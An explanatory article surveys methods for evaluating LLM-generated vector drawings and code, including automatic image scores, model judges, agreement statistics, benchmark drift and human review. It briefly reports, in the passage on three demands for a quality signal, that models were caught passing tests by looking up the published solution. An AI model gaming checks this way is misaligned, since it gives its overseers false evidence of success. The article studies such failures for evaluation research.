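# Evaluating code and images generated by language models when quality is hard to verify

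## Why a drawing or an application is hard to check

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code as well as prose, and much of that code produces things for people to look at or use: icons, diagrams, web pages, small games and office tools. Developers evaluate the results to compare models, to pick the best of several attempts at one request, or to train a model on the attempts that came out well. They can usually check a sorting routine by comparing its output with a known correct output, called a reference answer, but a drawing of a storm cloud has no reference answer. A computer can check that the drawing's code runs, but whether the result looks like a cloud, and how good it is, are matters of judgement.

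### A ball, a box and a game

Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is a text format that describes a picture as shapes, coordinates and colours, which is why a model that produces only text can draw with it. For the request "a red ball to the left of a blue box", a correct file can be this short:

```
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 200 100">
  <circle cx="40" cy="50" r="20" fill="red"/>
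  <rect x="120" y="30" width="40" height="40" fill="blue"/>
</svg>
```

The canvas is 200 units wide. The circle's centre is 40 units from the left edge, and the box begins at 120. If the 40 and the 120 are swapped, the file still parses (software reads it without an error) and still renders (a picture appears), with the same two shapes in the same two colours. But the circle is now on the right, so the picture is wrong. *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 921 pairs of drawings like these, where one meets the request and the other breaks a single requirement, such as a position, a colour or a count. One widely used automatic score ranked the correct drawing higher in fewer than half of the position pairs.

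Programs with moving graphics can fail in more ways. For example, a small game in which the player jumps between platforms might lower a falling player by 7 units each frame, then check whether the player's feet are exactly level with a platform. If the feet start at height 100 and the platform is at 60, the heights run 100, 93, 86, 79, 72, 65, 58, so the check never succeeds. The code compiles and the game starts, but the player falls through the platform.

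*PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, a version of Flappy Bird written by GPT-4o mini in which the bird flies straight through the pipes and the game never ends. The program doesn't crash or show an error message. Programmers usually guard against faults with unit tests, small programs that each run one piece of the code on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. Unit tests are poorly suited to this game because it places its pipes at random and the fault appears only during play.

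### Four questions

"Does it work?" can mean at least four things, and an output may do well on one and badly on the next.

| Question | Ball and box | Platform game | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | The file opens and a picture appears | The game starts and does not crash | A machine |
| Does it contain what the request asked for? | One red ball, one blue box, the ball on the left | A player, platforms, a way to win | A machine, if someone can write each item as an exact check |
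| Does it behave correctly? | Does not arise for a still picture | The player lands on the platforms | A machine, if the rule is exact |
| Is it good? | Proportions, colours, finish | Whether anyone would want to play it | Judgement |

Whether code runs is the easiest of these to check, but it is weak evidence of the others. Peng and colleagues had models write missing functions for 43 existing applications and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4, among the strongest of the 2025 models they tried, the code ran in 18.6% of the Python tasks, passed the unit tests in 13.0%, and worked in actual use in 9.9%. Newer models solve much more, but they fail in similar ways. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sets 72 tasks in which a model adds one rule or mechanism to an existing game. The best combination of model and tools solved 52.78% of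 them. In 74.3% of all the failed test scenarios, the submission ran but broke a rule of the game.

Che and colleagues also show that a program can check a game's behaviour without a language model. Their evaluator reads the game's internal state at every tick, the smallest step of the simulation, because a game can break its rules halfway through and still finish in a valid state. To make this possible, they kept a mechanic only if its correctness came down to a unique value, a legal order of events or a quantity that must stay constant, and they excluded everything that depended on how the game looks or feels. Of roughly 200 ideas, 72 made it through the whole process. This approach gives an exact verdict on behaviour, but it takes considerable labour and covers only some of what makes a game.

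Content is harder to check than the example of the ball and the box suggests. One inequality is enough there: the ball's right edge, 40 + 20, must be less than 120. No such inequality exists for a pelican riding a bicycle, a request that the programmer Simon Willison turned into an informal test of new models. Someone has to look at the picture and decide whether it shows a pelican. That is a judgment of prompt faithfulness, which is how far an output contains what was requested, regardless of how attractive it is. Liang and colleagues told their human annotators not to prefer an elaborate drawing that ignores the request over a plain but faithful one. *SVGEval* (2026), a framework for grading drawings made from text, separately scores the match with the request, the soundness of the geometry and the overall look, and defines all three in terms of the rendered image rather than the code.

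Even ordinary software can pass a full set of tests without being good. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which a model writes a fix and hidden tests grade it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 code changes by models, most of which had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, some for poor style and some because the fix did not work or broke other code. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

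### What a reference or a test adds

A reference answer is most useful when it is the only right answer, which is rare for pictures. For example, if the file above is the reference, a drawing with both shapes moved 40 units to the right still meets the request, but it differs from the reference over 29% of the canvas. The wrong drawing, with the 40 and the 120 exchanged, differs over only 22%, so choosing the drawing with fewer differing pixels would select the wrong one.

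Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues had the same problem with real images in *StarVector*. Their model turns a picture into SVG code, so its output can be compared with the original. On a drawing of a planet, its pixel error was 0.009, compared with 0.0012 for a rival program, even though it preserved the planet's colour gradient. Comparing the code instead of the pixels does not help much either. The line `<path d="M20 50a20 20 0 1 0 40 0a20 20 0 1 0-40 0" fill="red"/>` draws the same red ball as the circle above, but the two lines of text have almost nothing in common.

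A benchmark can have this problem without anyone noticing. In *Mage*, Liu and Tatar (2026) asked small open-weight models for games in the Unity engine and compared the results with hand-made originals, partly by matching the names of classes and events on the path to winning. When the models worked from a plain description, 43% of the games ran, but the match with the original was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all of that came from three originals that had no winning path to match. When the models also received an extract of the original's code, only 14% ran, but the match rose to between 0.82 and 1.00. Liu and Tatar conclude that the games written from descriptions were close to empty. Some may well have been, but a good game that used different names would have scored just as low.

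Unit tests should avoid this, because they can check what code does regardless of how it is written. In practice, they often accept only one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions, which is about one in six problems in the whole benchmark. (METR's maintainers found only one such case in 27 problems, but that sample is too small to contradict the audit.) OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the request never mentioned, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

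Che and colleagues guard against both faults by testing their evaluators. Each one must accept a second correct solution, built differently from the first, and reject a set of deliberately damaged ones. When they built an evaluator without the damaged versions, it accepted some incorrect submissions.

### Users who find out late what they wanted

Even careful tests don't help if nobody has specified what the output should be, and a request leaves most decisions open. The prompt "A red ball to the left of a blue box" doesn't specify size, background, or whether the two objects stand on the same ground. The person who typed it may have no view on the last point until they see a picture with the ball in mid-air. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats this as a basic obstacle because people often cannot spell out their expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission, and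 nobody can list the counterexamples in advance.

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people a set of generated interfaces and asked what each would keep or change. The participants made 332 requests for changes, and the requests conflicted. For the same pie chart of a party budget, one participant wanted to click into the slices, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third had no use for it at all. Several said that a polished look had kept them from thinking of changes. Because the researchers prompted for complaints, the total is weak evidence of how dissatisfied people would have been if left alone, but the disagreement over the chart still shows that people can want different things from the same interface.

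The same thing happens to people whose job is to grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners as they set up automatic checks on a model's text output. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output but discovered them while grading, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Because of it, a checklist written before anyone has seen an output will probably be incomplete. Adding a sample picture to the written request narrows the gap somewhat, and *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a drawing task that supplies both for that reason.

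### Judges and how to compare them

When evaluators have to rely on judgement, they collect it in one of two ways. In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same request and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In single-output scoring, a judge grades one output on a scale or against a checklist. Choosing between two drawings is easier than scoring one, but a comparison doesn't show whether the winner is correct.

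The judge may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model used as a grader. The usual measure of a judge is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which it gives the same verdict as another judge or a label. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) rate model judges of web pages by their agreement with experts because, they argue, web development has no single correct answer. They found that the model judges often failed to notice that two pages did the same thing in different ways, a weakness that follows from this lack of a single answer.

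Agreement can be high for no good reason. Say that people have marked 90 of 100 drawings as faithful and 10 as unfaithful. A judge that never opens the files passes 90 of them at random. On average it will pass 81 of the faithful drawings and fail 1 of the unfaithful ones, and so it agrees with the people in 82 cases out of 100. Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

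κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the blind judge, the formula gives (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0. A judge that passed the same number of drawings but agreed with the people in 92 cases would get about 0.56, and a perfect judge would get 1. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two judges. Liang and colleagues asked three annotators which of two drawings was more faithful, with ties allowed, and any two annotators gave the same answer 71.2% of the time. Their alpha is 0.568, which matches the formula's result if annotators would agree by chance in a third of cases. They chose to include many close pairs, so some of the disagreement reflects hard cases.

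*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing model judges, notes that when one label is rare, kappa and similar statistics can fall towards zero even for a judge that does well on the rare cases. It adds that correcting for chance is pointless when the truth is known. That applies to checking whether a file parses, but the correction is useful for drawings, where the "truth" is mostly other people's opinion.

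Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs, and report that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the labels are spread quite evenly. The agreement rate also excludes comparisons that the experts judged to be ties, and if the kappa includes them, that would lower it further. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how a study handled ties.

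### Three demands on a quality signal

Matching people's verdicts is one thing to ask of a quality signal, meaning any score or verdict that stands in for quality. The Qwen Team, which needs such signals to train models, asks for three. The signal has to be cheap enough to produce at the scale of training. It has to reflect intent, so that it captures what the user really wanted and not some narrow substitute. (The paper's own word is "faithfulness", which is wider than prompt faithfulness: intent includes wishes that never made it into the request.) And it has to resist gaming, which means staying accurate while training pushes a model to score well on it. The Qwen Team argues that the common methods each meet only two of these demands:

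| Method | Cheap at scale | Reflects intent | Resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin layer of it | Relatively well |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is based on argument rather than measurement, and some of its entries overstate how reliable a check is. The Qwen Team caught its models passing tests by looking up the published solution. Expert review is also less consistent than it appears in the table. METR mixed 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had already accepted, into the changes its maintainers were reviewing, and the maintainers approved about 68% of them.

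## Automatic scores for generated pictures

Expert review is too slow and costly to repeat for every drawing a model makes, so most benchmarks for generated pictures use a program that gives each picture a numerical score. Researchers developed nearly all of these programs for photographs and other pictures stored as pixels, so an evaluator has to render an SVG file before scoring it. The programs fall into four main families.

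| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Needs a reference picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | The picture and a reference picture | The average difference, 0 if the two are identical | Yes |
| Image-text similarity | The picture and the request | A measure of how closely they match | No |
| Reward model trained on people's choices | The picture and the request | A number that should be higher for the picture people would choose | No |
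| Probability of "yes" | The picture and a question made from the request | A probability from 0 to 1 | No |

### Comparing pixels

The usual pixel measure is the mean squared error. A program subtracts the reference value from the generated value for each of the three colour channels in every pixel, squares the differences, and averages the squares. With colour values from 0 to 1, two identical pictures score 0, and an all-black picture compared with an all-white one scores 1.

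The ball and box example showed that comparing pixels can go wrong when a request has more than one good answer. It is also a poor fit for vector drawings, whose quality depends largely on geometry, such as closed outlines, even spacing and symmetry. *SVGEval* argues that a pixel comparison barely registers faults of this kind. Converting a drawing to pixels also creates meaningless differences, which come from the choice of resolution and from antialiasing, the blending of colours along an edge.

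For example, if the blue box on a white canvas is rendered at one pixel per unit and moved half a unit to the right, nobody would notice, but 80 pixels along its left and right edges would turn pale blue. Their squared errors add up to about 13, if a pixel that changes from black to white counts as 1. If the picture also has a black outline 2 units thick, a 3-unit gap in the outline is a visible fault, but it affects only 6 pixels and adds 6. Rendering everything at twice the size doubles the mean squared error of the shift and leaves that of the gap the same, although neither file has changed.

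Some newer scores compare the features of two pictures instead of their pixels. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that reflects shapes and textures, and the score measures how far apart the two lists are. LPIPS and DINO similarity are common examples, and both still need a reference picture. Another common score, FID, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, so it can't grade a single drawing.

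### Comparing a picture with its text

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, removed the need for a reference. Their score uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the web. CLIP turns a picture into a vector, in their version a list of 512 numbers, and turns a text into another vector of the same length. Training increased the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching pairs and reduced it for mismatched pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) For a text vector c and a picture vector v, the score is:

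CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues found that the cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over most of the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75, and the ranking of the pictures stays the same. The score is also fast to compute, as one consumer graphics card processed about 4,000 pairs a minute.

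CLIPScore was designed to grade captions of existing photographs, and it detects wrong nouns well. Given a correct caption and a copy with one noun replaced, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the correct one higher 87.2% of the time. Benchmarks for generated pictures instead use it to compare pictures against a fixed text, and their prompts often depend on more than nouns.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe CLIP's text vector as a "bag of words" because it can fail to separate "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". They tested CLIPScore on Winoground, a set of puzzles with two pictures and two captions each. In one version of the test, solving a puzzle means giving the right picture the higher score for each caption. Guessing solves 25% of the puzzles, people solve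 88.5%, and CLIPScore solves 11.5%. CLIPScore can do worse than guessing because, when two captions have nearly the same vector, the same picture usually scores higher for both, so one of the two choices is wrong.

### Learning from people's choices

The next family of scores is reward models, which learn from human preferences to give an output a number. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected preferences through a web app. A user typed a request, saw two pictures and picked one, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The researchers used these choices to train PickScore. Annotators for *ImageReward* (2023) rated pictures for their match with the request, their fidelity and their harmlessness, then ranked them by preference, which produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 requests. HPS (Human Preference Score) also learns from people's judgments of generated pictures.

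In each case, training adjusts an existing model so that it tends to give the picture people preferred a higher score. PickScore and HPS v2 start from CLIP, and ImageReward starts from a similar model called BLIP. The extra training did little to help these models handle word order. On the same Winoground task, Lin and colleagues measured scores of 12.5% for PickScore, 7.8% for HPS v2 and 15.3% for ImageReward.

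One reason may be that a preference mixes faithfulness to the prompt with looks. Someone choosing between two pictures of a horse can pick the one with better light without checking whether the horse is eating what the prompt specified. For *RULER* (2026), a method for training models to draw SVGs, ten annotators scored 900 drawings for quality. The rank correlation with their ranking was 0.55 for CLIP, 0.61 for an aesthetic score and 0.79 for a model judge working from a written rubric (1 would be the same order and 0 no relation). The drawings came from three models of very different strength, so the differences in quality were probably large, and all three correlations might be lower for drawings closer in quality.

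### The probability of "yes"

Lin and colleagues proposed a different approach, VQAScore, named after visual question answering. They put the request into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.", and give it to a vision-language model together with the picture. Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. VQAScore is the probability of "Yes":

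VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, question)

The probability of a "yes" gives a finer score than the answer alone. If two drawings both get a "yes", one with probability 0.97 and the other with 0.58, the evaluator can rank them by probability.

In many vision-language models, the picture comes before the question, so the question cannot affect how the model encodes the picture. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can affect the encoding. On Winoground and a similar test, VQAScore's results were two to five times as high as those of scores such as CLIPScore and PickScore. *DEPICT*, a score from October 2026, still uses almost the same question as VQAScore for one of its parts and adds more specific questions.

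### How the scores do on drawings

Liang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these scores on vector drawings in November 2026. The first of its two parts has 1,842 constructed pairs, each with one of eight kinds of error. Half are the 921 pairs of drawings described earlier. Each of the others consists of two descriptions of one drawing, and the score is used to choose between them.

The researchers built the pairs differently depending on the type of error. For counting, missing parts and long requests, a program edited a correct SVG file, for instance by deleting one of several identical objects. For mistaken objects, the researchers searched for a lookalike. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both drawings for the remaining types and for some of the counting pairs. Three annotators then checked that one drawing was fully faithful and the other was not. All three confirmed this for nearly all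 the final pairs, and experts approved the remaining 43.

The table shows how often each score ranked the correct drawing higher. Guessing would give 50%. The model grader is Qwen3.5-122B, a vision-language model that the researchers asked to rate each drawing's faithfulness from 1 to 5. They counted equal ratings as failures.

| Kind of error | CLIP | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | VQAScore | Model grader |
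|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something forbidden is present (negation) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 44.7% | 43.9% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Colour or other property on the wrong object | 62.8% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 85.1% | 95.9% | 98.3% |
| Wrong relative size | 50.8% | 56.5% | 73.4% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 77.4% |
| Wrong position (spatial relation) | 45.5% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 78.9% | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| Wrong object | 78.9% | 88.6% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
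| Wrong count | 61.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Missing part | 69.3% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| One error in a long request | 74.8% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 87.4% | 84.5% | 85.4% |

CLIP scored 45.5% on positions (56 of 123 pairs), which is close enough to half that it could be chance. Its results on relative size are no better. So a benchmark that uses CLIP to compare models gives almost no evidence of whether they put objects in the right place.

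HPS v2.1 scores 100% on counting and below 50% on negation. A bias towards fuller pictures could explain both results. In many of the counting pairs, the wrong drawing is the right one with an object deleted, so a score that favours the fuller picture will be correct without any counting. In the negation pairs, the wrong drawing contains something extra, so the same bias gives the wrong answer. The pairs with two descriptions support this explanation, because both descriptions are scored against the same picture and the bias cannot help. On these pairs, HPS drops from 99.0% to 34.8% on missing parts and from 100% to 85% on counting, while its result on negation rises to 99.2%.

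The second part of the test uses real drawings from three small open models and three large commercial ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The alpha of 0.568 mentioned earlier comes from 2,000 pairs of these drawings. All three annotators gave the same answer for 58.6% of those pairs. Liang and colleagues then removed ties and unresolved cases, which left 1,327 pairs with a winner. On these, an individual annotator matched the final label 87.5% of the time on average, although one of the three did so only 77.6% of the time.

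The scores differ less on these pairs, and their order changes. HPS v2.1 agreed with the label in 84.1% of cases, PickScore in 83.3%, ImageReward in 82.4%, VQAScore in 79.8% and CLIP in 76.9%. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer image-text similarity model, did best among the existing scores at 86.1%, although it had ranked only 62.6% of the constructed position pairs correctly. Real drawings often contain several errors, and the more faithful drawing in a pair is probably better in other ways too, so a score can do well here without detecting the error that matters.

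The labelling process slightly favours the scores. After running them, the researchers re-examined pairs where several scores contradicted the human label, but not pairs where the scores and the label agreed. They corrected 12 labels and removed 25 pairs.

The model grader had the lowest accuracy on real outputs, 75.4%, mostly because it gave both drawings the same rating in 17.9% of the pairs. It reversed the human order in only 6.7%. When it rated one drawing higher, it agreed with the human order 91.8% of the time. A finer scale helped a little. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, changing from a five-point to a ten-point scale reduced ties from 27.1% to 22.7% and raised accuracy from 65.5% to 70.7%.

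Accuracy rose much further, to 85.0%, when Liang and colleagues asked the same small model a single yes-or-no question about the whole request and used the probability of "yes" as the score, even though they counted a win only when scores differed by at least 0.01. The grader's instructions and settings also changed in other ways, but a coarse scale clearly discards much of what a model can distinguish.

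Requiring a minimum difference between scores can mislead. PickScore's values all lie within a few hundredths of one another, so a minimum of 0.01 turns most of its correct choices into ties. This reduces its result on the constructed drawings from 79.9% to 31.3%, even though its ranking is no worse.

### When people reject the stronger generator

All the scores did worse on real pairs in which the drawing from a stronger generator lost. Claude Opus 4.6 won 398 of its comparisons and lost 31. The model grader was correct in 87.7% of the wins but 19.4% of the losses, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 29.0%. From here on, a win again requires a difference of 0.01. GPT-5.4 lost 36 comparisons, and accuracy dropped by a similar amount on those. For SVGen, the weakest generator, the scores instead did worse on the 149 pairs it won.

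Liang and colleagues suggest that the scores may reflect the polished style of strong generators, but they leave the cause open. The samples are small, and the pairs differ in difficulty and in the kinds of error they contain. Ties also make the drop look worse than it is. In the 31 pairs that Claude lost, the grader chose correctly 6 times, preferred Claude's drawing only 4 times, and scored the other 21 as ties.

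Labelling mistakes could also explain some of the drop. Suppose Claude's drawing was more faithful in 410 of the 429 pairs and 3% of the labels are wrong. About 12 of Claude's true wins would then be labelled as losses, along with about 18 real losses. A score that was always right would agree with the label for only about 60% of these 30 or so apparent losses. The 3% is an assumption, but it shows that even a low error rate can greatly affect a small group of unusual results. Without a larger sample and repeated labels, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from style.

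### Breaking a request into questions

A single score for the whole request doesn't show what is wrong with a drawing. *TIFA* (2023) introduced a more informative method for pixel pictures. A language model writes multiple-choice questions from the request, a vision model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Some questions only make sense if the answer to another question is "yes". If a drawing has no ball, asking whether the ball is red is pointless, and a vision model might still answer "yes".

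A later method, the Davidsonian Scene Graph, therefore arranges the questions in a graph and gives no credit for a question whose prerequisite has failed. Liang and colleagues use a softer version of this rule in SVGFaith-Score. One model reads the request, without the picture, and writes a list of requirements as yes-or-no questions, noting which depend on which. A second model answers each question from the rendering. The wording always makes "yes" the good answer, so a request without flowers leads to a question about whether the image is free of them. For each requirement i, the score q is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The program then applies a discount for every prerequisite j:

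gᵢ = qᵢ × product over all prerequisites j of [(1 − α) + α × qⱼ]

S = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Prerequisites include indirect ones, and each counts once. The parameter α sets the strength of the discount. When α is 0, there is no discount and the total is a plain average. When α is 1 and answers are exactly 0 or 1, a failed prerequisite reduces everything that depends on it to zero, as in the older method. Liang and colleagues set α to 0.5.

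Here is the calculation for a drawing of the ball and the box, leaving out the colour of the box to keep it short:

| Requirement | q | Discount | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a ball | 0.9 | none | 0.900 |
| There is a box | 0.6 | none | 0.600 |
| The ball is red | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.760 |
| The ball is left of the box | 0.2 | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.76 | 0.152 |

The four values add up to 2.412, and dividing by 4 gives a total of about 0.60. Without the discount, the total would be 0.625. The individual rows matter more than the total because they show that the box is hard to recognise and the ball is probably in the wrong place.

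SVGFaith-Score ranked 96.5% of the constructed drawing pairs and 89.8% of the real pairs correctly. With the required difference of 0.01, it ranked 88.0% of the real pairs correctly, compared with 85.0% when the same small model was asked the single question. The graph therefore improves accuracy by three percentage points and also provides an explanation of the result.

The method still makes mistakes. It was right in 92.7% of the drawing pairs on negation, where VQAScore made no errors, and in 90.3% on relative size. It was right in only 16 of the 31 pairs that Claude lost. It also depends on a good list of requirements. When the researchers replaced their specially trained question writer with the standard version of the same model, the standard version usually reached its 40,000-token limit before producing any questions, and accuracy on real pairs fell to 7.3%. The method's probabilities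 aren't calibrated, so an answer of 0.8 won't necessarily be right 80% of the time.

Averaging can also hide a serious error. If a clean drawing has the ball and the box the wrong way round, the answers might be 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Its total would be 0.72, higher than that of the drawing in the table, even though it breaks the one requirement that makes the request more than a list of objects. Each error affects the total even less when the request is long. One example in the paper has 22 requirements, so failing one that nothing else depends on lowers the total by less than 0.05. This does little harm when the score is only used to rank two drawings, but it makes a fixed pass mark hard to justify.

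### Scores adapted to vector drawings

SVGFaith-Score works from the rendering and uses a general vision model to answer its questions. Other researchers have adapted the score itself to vector drawings. Zini, Frigieri and colleagues (2025), in *SVGauge*, combine a comparison of pictures with a comparison of texts:

SVGauge = 0.6 × S_image + 0.4 × S_text

For the image part, a vision network turns the generated drawing and a reference drawing into vectors. The program rescales these using statistics from a collection of vector drawings, so that features common to all such drawings don't dominate. It then takes the cosine similarity. For the text part, a captioning model describes the generated drawing, and the program compares this description with the original request, giving slightly more weight to rare words. The image part can give too low a score to a faithful drawing that looks different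 from the reference, and the text part is meant to compensate. But if the caption doesn't mention where the ball is, the text part can't detect a swap.

Zini and colleagues had 40 people give 2,461 ratings of how well drawings by eight language models matched the requests. On individual drawings, SVGauge had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for CLIPScore, 0.35 for DINO similarity and 0.14 for LPIPS (with its sign reversed, since a lower LPIPS is better). Without its image part, which needs a reference drawing, SVGauge fell to 0.37, slightly below CLIPScore, so its advantage depends on having a reference. The collection also contained blank pictures, which automatically received the lowest rating and are presumably easy to identify, so the correlations might be lower on the output of current models.

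For whole generators, the paper reports much higher correlations, 0.91 for SVGauge and 0.76 for DINO similarity and LPIPS. These figures could easily change because they are based on only eight generators. Correlating the scores with the average ratings that Zini and colleagues print next to them gives 0.92 for DINO similarity and 0.96 for LPIPS, which would put both ahead of SVGauge.

Cipriano, Zini and colleagues introduced SVG-Score in 2026. According to Liang and colleagues, Cipriano's team adapted CLIP's networks to SVG data and human preferences, and also trained a vision-language model to predict people's ratings. SVGauge leaves its networks unchanged and fits only the rescaling and the two weights to the new material. Liang and colleagues tested neither score, so their results don't show which is more accurate.

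A trained judge can also read the SVG code, which may show an open outline or a misplaced coordinate. The scorer in *SVGEval* uses both the code and the rendered picture. On a scale from 1 to 5, its ratings differed from human ratings by 0.58 points on average, compared with 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model tested. Training the scorer without the code raised the error only slightly, to 0.62 points, while training it without the picture raised it to 0.96, so most of the useful information comes from the picture.

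### How a fixed test drifts

A score that agrees with people today can stop agreeing with them as the pictures change. The best evidence comes from pictures produced as pixels. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined GenEval, a popular 2023 test with 553 short requests such as "a toothbrush above a bus". GenEval finds objects with a detector, calculates their positions from their bounding boxes, and identifies colours with CLIP. When it came out, it matched human judgement for 83% of pictures.

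Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. The oldest, Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 44.8% on the automatic test GenEval and 42.5% with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% on GenEval and 93.1% with people, a gap of 17.7 percentage points. GenEval also ranked Gemini below another model, Bagel, although people rated Gemini 5.4 points higher than Bagel. Research papers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, which is much less than the test's error for Gemini.

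The pictures had changed, while the requests and the detector had stayed the same. The detector learned from photographs in which dining tables usually have people or chairs around them and toothbrushes are in bathrooms or in someone's hand. When Bagel drew a toothbrush above a bus, as requested, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Position rules fail in a similar way. A suitcase under a table is likely to count as wrong because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much.

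A later check supports this. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving generated pictures, used GPT-5.5 to review 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 could also be wrong, and the review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many bad pictures GenEval passed.

The drift continues when a vision-language model replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version's scores matched human judgments well on pictures from generators older than that version, but less well on pictures from newer ones.

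Soft-TIFA uses one question about each object, property, number and relation in a request and combines the probabilities of the right answers. Their arithmetic mean estimates how many of the details are correct. Their geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the N probabilities, estimates whether the whole picture is correct. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", one generator got everything right except the two numbers, so five of the seven probabilities were about 0.99 and two were almost zero. The arithmetic mean was still 0.71 because the five high probabilities offset the two low ones, while the geometric mean was 0.01.

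Kamath and colleagues compared the scores by the chance that a correct picture gets a higher score than an incorrect one. With the newest Qwen model, this was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy on newer generators. But with GPT-4o answering the questions, VQAScore was slightly better than Soft-TIFA (91.2% versus 90.6%), so the advantage of separate questions depends on the model that answers them.

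Scores can be inaccurate even when they produce a good ranking. On the new test of 800 harder requests, people judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures fully correct, while Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was 44.6%. For verbs such as "chasing" or "playing with", Soft-TIFA's scores were too low. People accepted 65.0% of the results from the four newest generators, while Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4%.

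## How well people detect errors in generated code

Researchers test automatic image scores against people's judgments, which is reasonable because anyone can see whether a ball is to the left of a box. People can't see most of what a program does, and an error may appear only with an input that nobody has tried. To measure how many errors people miss in generated code, researchers need code whose errors they already know. Few studies have used such code. Many more ask people how they check code, but the answers describe habits and don't show how many errors those habits catch.

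### Judging one line of code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, judge assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. For a function that sorts a list, an assertion might state that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. Some researchers hope that developers can review a few assertions written by a model instead of reading a whole program, but this only works if developers notice when an assertion is wrong.

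The experiment used 26 short functions from HumanEval, OpenAI's 2021 set of programming exercises. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, each written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion counted as incorrect if it raised an error for at least one correct result, the same fault that OpenAI found in many of SWE-bench Verified's tests. Participants read the function's description and its code, which they could assume was correct. They decided whether the assertion described the function's behaviour accurately and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

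Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

This is only slightly better than guessing. If half of the assertions were incorrect, Cohen's kappa between the participants' verdicts and the truth would be about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

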